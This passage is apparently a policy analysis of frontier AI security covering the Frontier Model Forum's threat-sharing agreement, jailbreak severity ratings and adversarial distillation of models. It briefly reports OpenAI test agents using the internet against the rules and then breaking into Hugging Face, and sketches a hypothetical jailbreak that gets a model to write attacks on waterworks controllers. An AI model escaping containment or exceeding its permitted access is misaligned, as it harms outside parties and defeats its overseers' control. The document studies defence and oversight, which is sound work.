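The measures Rosen recommends resemble those in RAND's higher security levels. According to Vidhi Santosh Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, they include isolating systems from external networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies.

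In *Out of Bounds*, an August commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Aalok Mehta (2026) treats the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence of deep flaws in frontier developers' cybersecurity practices and in the regulation of AI. That incident involved agents getting out. A company could fail to contain its agents and still guard its weights well, although weak network boundaries would weaken both protections.

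The reported ratings cover only two of the Forum's six members. They are weak evidence of the quality of the Forum's advice, since a company may have ignored it or gone well beyond it, but better evidence of whether voluntary advice is enough. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

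The Frontier Model Forum suggests independent audits but does not require them for membership. The example in its brief is SOC 3, an accounting-profession standard under which an auditor issues a short public report on a company's general controls. A company could pass such an audit without anyone having tried to steal its model weights. For SL3, RAND recommends that the company hire an elite team, give the team employee credentials and substantial funding, and have it attack the system that protects the weights.

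## Sharing threat information and the case of copied models

Attackers often try the same method on several companies, so a company that stops an attack could help the others by warning them. But rivals have good reason not to, because a warning may expose a weakness in the sender's product and a competitor may benefit from it. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and technical experts to determine what the companies could share. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement meant to make it safer to share such warnings.

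### What the members may share

Only members may take part. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.
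- **Threats** are attempts to get into models or manipulate them without authorisation. A member might pass on who is attacking, by what route, and which technical traces give the attacker away.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

A chatbot that gives customers wrong answers about their taxes would not normally qualify. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that warnings go to the people working on that problem.

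The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the issue brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. They include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, fixing the recipient's own weaknesses and training models to be safer.

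Suppose Bellwick belonged to the Forum and warned the other members that its new model could find serious flaws in hospital software on its own. Another member could use the warning to write a test for its own models, but not to advertise or to work out how to match Bellwick's performance. The last restriction will be hard to enforce, because the most valuable part of the warning may be the fact that such a model is possible, and researchers can't forget that once they have read it.

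Three areas of law complicate sharing threat information. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another, because exchanging information can help them fix prices or avoid competing. Sharing jailbreaks seems harmless in that respect, but if several members delayed their releases after reading the same warning, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to restrict supply.

Trade secrets lose their legal protection if the owner does not take reasonable steps to keep them secret, so members need firm confidentiality terms before they explain how a safeguard works. US export rules can also treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even when both people are in the United States.

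The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But in June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. Legal uncertainty was apparently still hindering information sharing more than a year after the signing.

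### One jailbreak, from warning to attack

In the May brief, the Forum compares sharing with incident reporting and incident response.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continually | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as the company identifies an incident |
| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company notifying an authority | The affected company, with outside help if needed |
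| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

Suppose an outside researcher shows Bellwick a prompt that gets its model to write working attacks on the controllers in waterworks. Bellwick chooses to share this information with the other members before anyone has misused the prompt. One member finds that a slightly altered version works on its own model too, and trains a filter to catch both versions.

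Two weeks later, while Bellwick is still testing its own filter, a criminal who has found the same wording uses it against a water company. Bellwick's staff close the account, block the wording, search the logs for other users who have tried it, and warn the water company. They may bring in forensic consultants or lawyers. This is incident response, and it will go much better if they have rehearsed it.

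Bellwick may also have to report the attack to an authority, depending on whether the law defines it as a reportable incident. The deadline may fall while Bellwick's staff are still reading the logs. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis lead to premature and unreliable reports. A regulator could avoid this by accepting a short first notice and a fuller account later.

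The Forum worries most that reporting duties will discourage sharing. If warning the other members had triggered a duty to report, Bellwick's lawyers might have advised it to keep quiet. The Forum therefore wants near misses and early warning signs to go through voluntary channels, and only incidents above a clear threshold to go to an authority.

This fear is reasonable, but the arrangement means the authority may never hear about near misses. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed its test agents using the internet against the rules, weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the Forum's scheme, sharing that information would probably have been voluntary. Hugging Face is not a member, so a warning sent only through the members' channel would not have reached it.

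### What came of the first year

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts (requests that could come from either a defender or an attacker), including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising".

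The Forum has not published the number of warnings, described a case in which one prevented harm, or reported any outside check of its account. When it announced the agreement, it gave two examples of earlier briefings, one on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and one on OpenAI's threat reports. Both covered material that was going to become public anyway.

The Forum has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but much less reason to withhold statistics on the warnings. It could publish how many warnings went out, how often a recipient found the same flaw in its own model, and how long the repairs took, without helping attackers much. It could also publish how many of the six members had sent a warning. That number matters because members of a voluntary scheme may be tempted to read everyone else's warnings without sending any.

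The text of the agreement is not public either. One contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, could not tell whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement. The contributor still saw promise in private channels, because a company's lawyers might approve sharing safety research with rivals even if they would never approve publishing it.

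### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

Meserole told Congress that channels for sharing threat information should prioritize useful information over volume. The Forum's November rating framework could help members decide which shared jailbreaks to deal with first. Its four categories closely match those in Anthropic's earlier draft, which has more detail on how such a rating can work.

Under Anthropic's draft, assessors score a jailbreak in each category, and the total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools stays at level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

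Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating therefore applies only to the date it was made, and members that exchange old ratings will need to recheck them.

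Outside researchers complain instead about how developers respond to reports of jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He found that developers listen but dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and do not guarantee that they will act.

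Anthropic's draft partly answers him by letting assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. A company that dislikes the result could still dispute the underlying scores, but with a shared scale it would at least have to say which ones. Somebody would still have to decide how quickly a level 3 jailbreak needs fixing.

Governments may want such a scale as much as researchers do. Anthropic published its draft as it brought back its model Claude Fable 5 after a brief suspension. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes the suspension to export controls. Anthropic said a common framework would let developers and governments discuss the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms.

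### Why copying is hard to detect

Adversarial distillation is a good test of information sharing because a single company often cannot see the whole attack. Distillers need only the answers that the company already sends to its customers, so they don't have to get past the defences that protect the weights from theft. For the same reason, the limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends for weights are little use against distillation.

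The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers the distiller collects. A developer can therefore limit the copy's quality by stopping a campaign, even halfway through.

Distillers particularly want a model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers usually hide. They also use models to write training examples and to grade the answers of the model they are building. The Forum says detection is a significant technical challenge because each of these methods also has innocent uses. For example, a university that uses Bellwick's model to grade the answers of its own small research model would send requests much like a distiller's.

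*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four kinds of evidence that a developer can use: the content of the requests, the customer's identity, the network the requests come from, and the customer's behaviour over time. Unauthorised resellers can obscure most of this by sending requests through accounts that are not in the distiller's name and mixing them with other customers' translation and coding work. The developer still receives the requests but cannot easily tell that they belong together.

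A distiller can also spread its requests across several sellers. If Bellwick sells access to its model through its own website and two cloud companies, and the distiller splits its requests evenly among them, each company sees only a third. The cloud companies may not be free to tell Bellwick what they see. Amazon Web Services, for example, promises not to share users' inputs or the model's answers with the companies that make the models. Bellwick may therefore be unable to see what people ask its model through those services.

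On 23 February 2026, the day the Forum published its brief, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

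Nobody knows how much the three companies gained. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that, by another estimate, DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model, and concludes that each company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". If the tokens were split evenly, each share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is still a lot more data but only about one order of magnitude.

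The volume is also a poor measure of the benefit. Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS infers that distillation works, partly on the grounds that companies in such a competitive market would hardly bother with it otherwise. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the gain is modest or large.

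### Theft, safety and commercial interest

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described this as a strong first step but called for more explicit government oversight. Later that month, the White House's science and technology office described "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models. US agencies issued their own warning in September.

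FDD calls this theft, as does the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, has questioned that label. Someone who copies the weights takes something the company never offered, whereas a distiller uses answers that the company supplied, but in a way its terms forbid. The clearest crimes may lie in how the distiller got access. CNAS suggests that using fraudulent credentials could amount to wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer.

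In its brief, the Forum treats distillation as a safety and security risk and does not use the word "theft". The risk is that a copy can keep the original's coding skills, for example, but little or none of its safety training.

This is a good argument about dangerous abilities, but the Forum's own distinction is largely about permission. If a model's licence allows distillation, anyone may distil it and leave out the safeguards, and the Forum would class that as authorised. A rival that copied only Bellwick's skill at translating novels would break Bellwick's terms without endangering the public. CNAS's definition covers only unauthorised copying that benefits a foreign adversary, so it would exclude the same copying by an American start-up.

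Safety and commercial interests align most closely when the copied ability is something like hacking and the copier is likely to release the copy without safeguards. They can conflict when a developer hides its model's reasoning, which makes copying harder but also makes it harder for outside researchers to check how the model reached an answer.

The members' interests differ too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud platforms that offer models from the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused. CNAS notes that cloud providers profit from offering a wide choice of models and do not depend on any one model staying ahead. Google also develops leading models, so it has an interest in keeping those ahead as well.

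Distillation should be one of the easiest things for Anthropic and OpenAI to share information about, because a company that reports a copying campaign appears as the victim, while one that reports a dangerous flaw in its own model has to admit a failure. If the members cooperate well against distillation, that is only weak evidence that they also tell one another about their embarrassing mistakes.

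The law hinders information sharing even on copied models. CNAS judges that companies' current defences are insufficient on their own, and blames legal uncertainty, resellers, and distillers who adapt faster than policy does. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress added an exemption. But distillers misuse a commercial service without necessarily breaking into anything, so it is unclear whether these rules cover sharing information about them. The Stored Communications Act also restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records.

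CNAS wants the authorities to confirm that companies may exchange account details, network addresses and hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets two companies check whether they have received the same prompt without revealing it to each other. Social media companies already use hashes to find terrorist videos that people repost. The method would probably work less well against distillation, because distillers ask varied questions to get varied answers. CNAS also allows for matching similar hashes, which would catch a reworded prompt more easily than a new one.

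### A members' channel or a wider exchange

CNAS considers the Forum a plausible base for this work if it admits more companies. xAI, a leading American developer, is not a member, and neither is OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and can see which customers sent them. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

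The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a separate exchange in August 2026. Two months earlier, Meserole had argued against setting up new institutions, telling Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective. Companies already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, and established industry groups exchange warnings about ordinary cyber threats. In his view, policymakers should make sure these channels and groups can handle information about frontier models.

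He is probably right about speed. The Forum took about a year to agree terms among companies that already worked together, and a new body would have to repeat much of that work. A small group is also safer for the most sensitive material, because each extra recipient of a working jailbreak could leak it. But companies outside the group don't benefit from the trust among its six members.

The members could share working jailbreaks and details of dangerous capabilities only with each other, and share the addresses and account patterns of known attackers with a much wider group. A company like Hugging Face can block attackers' traffic to its servers without knowing how someone else's safeguards failed.
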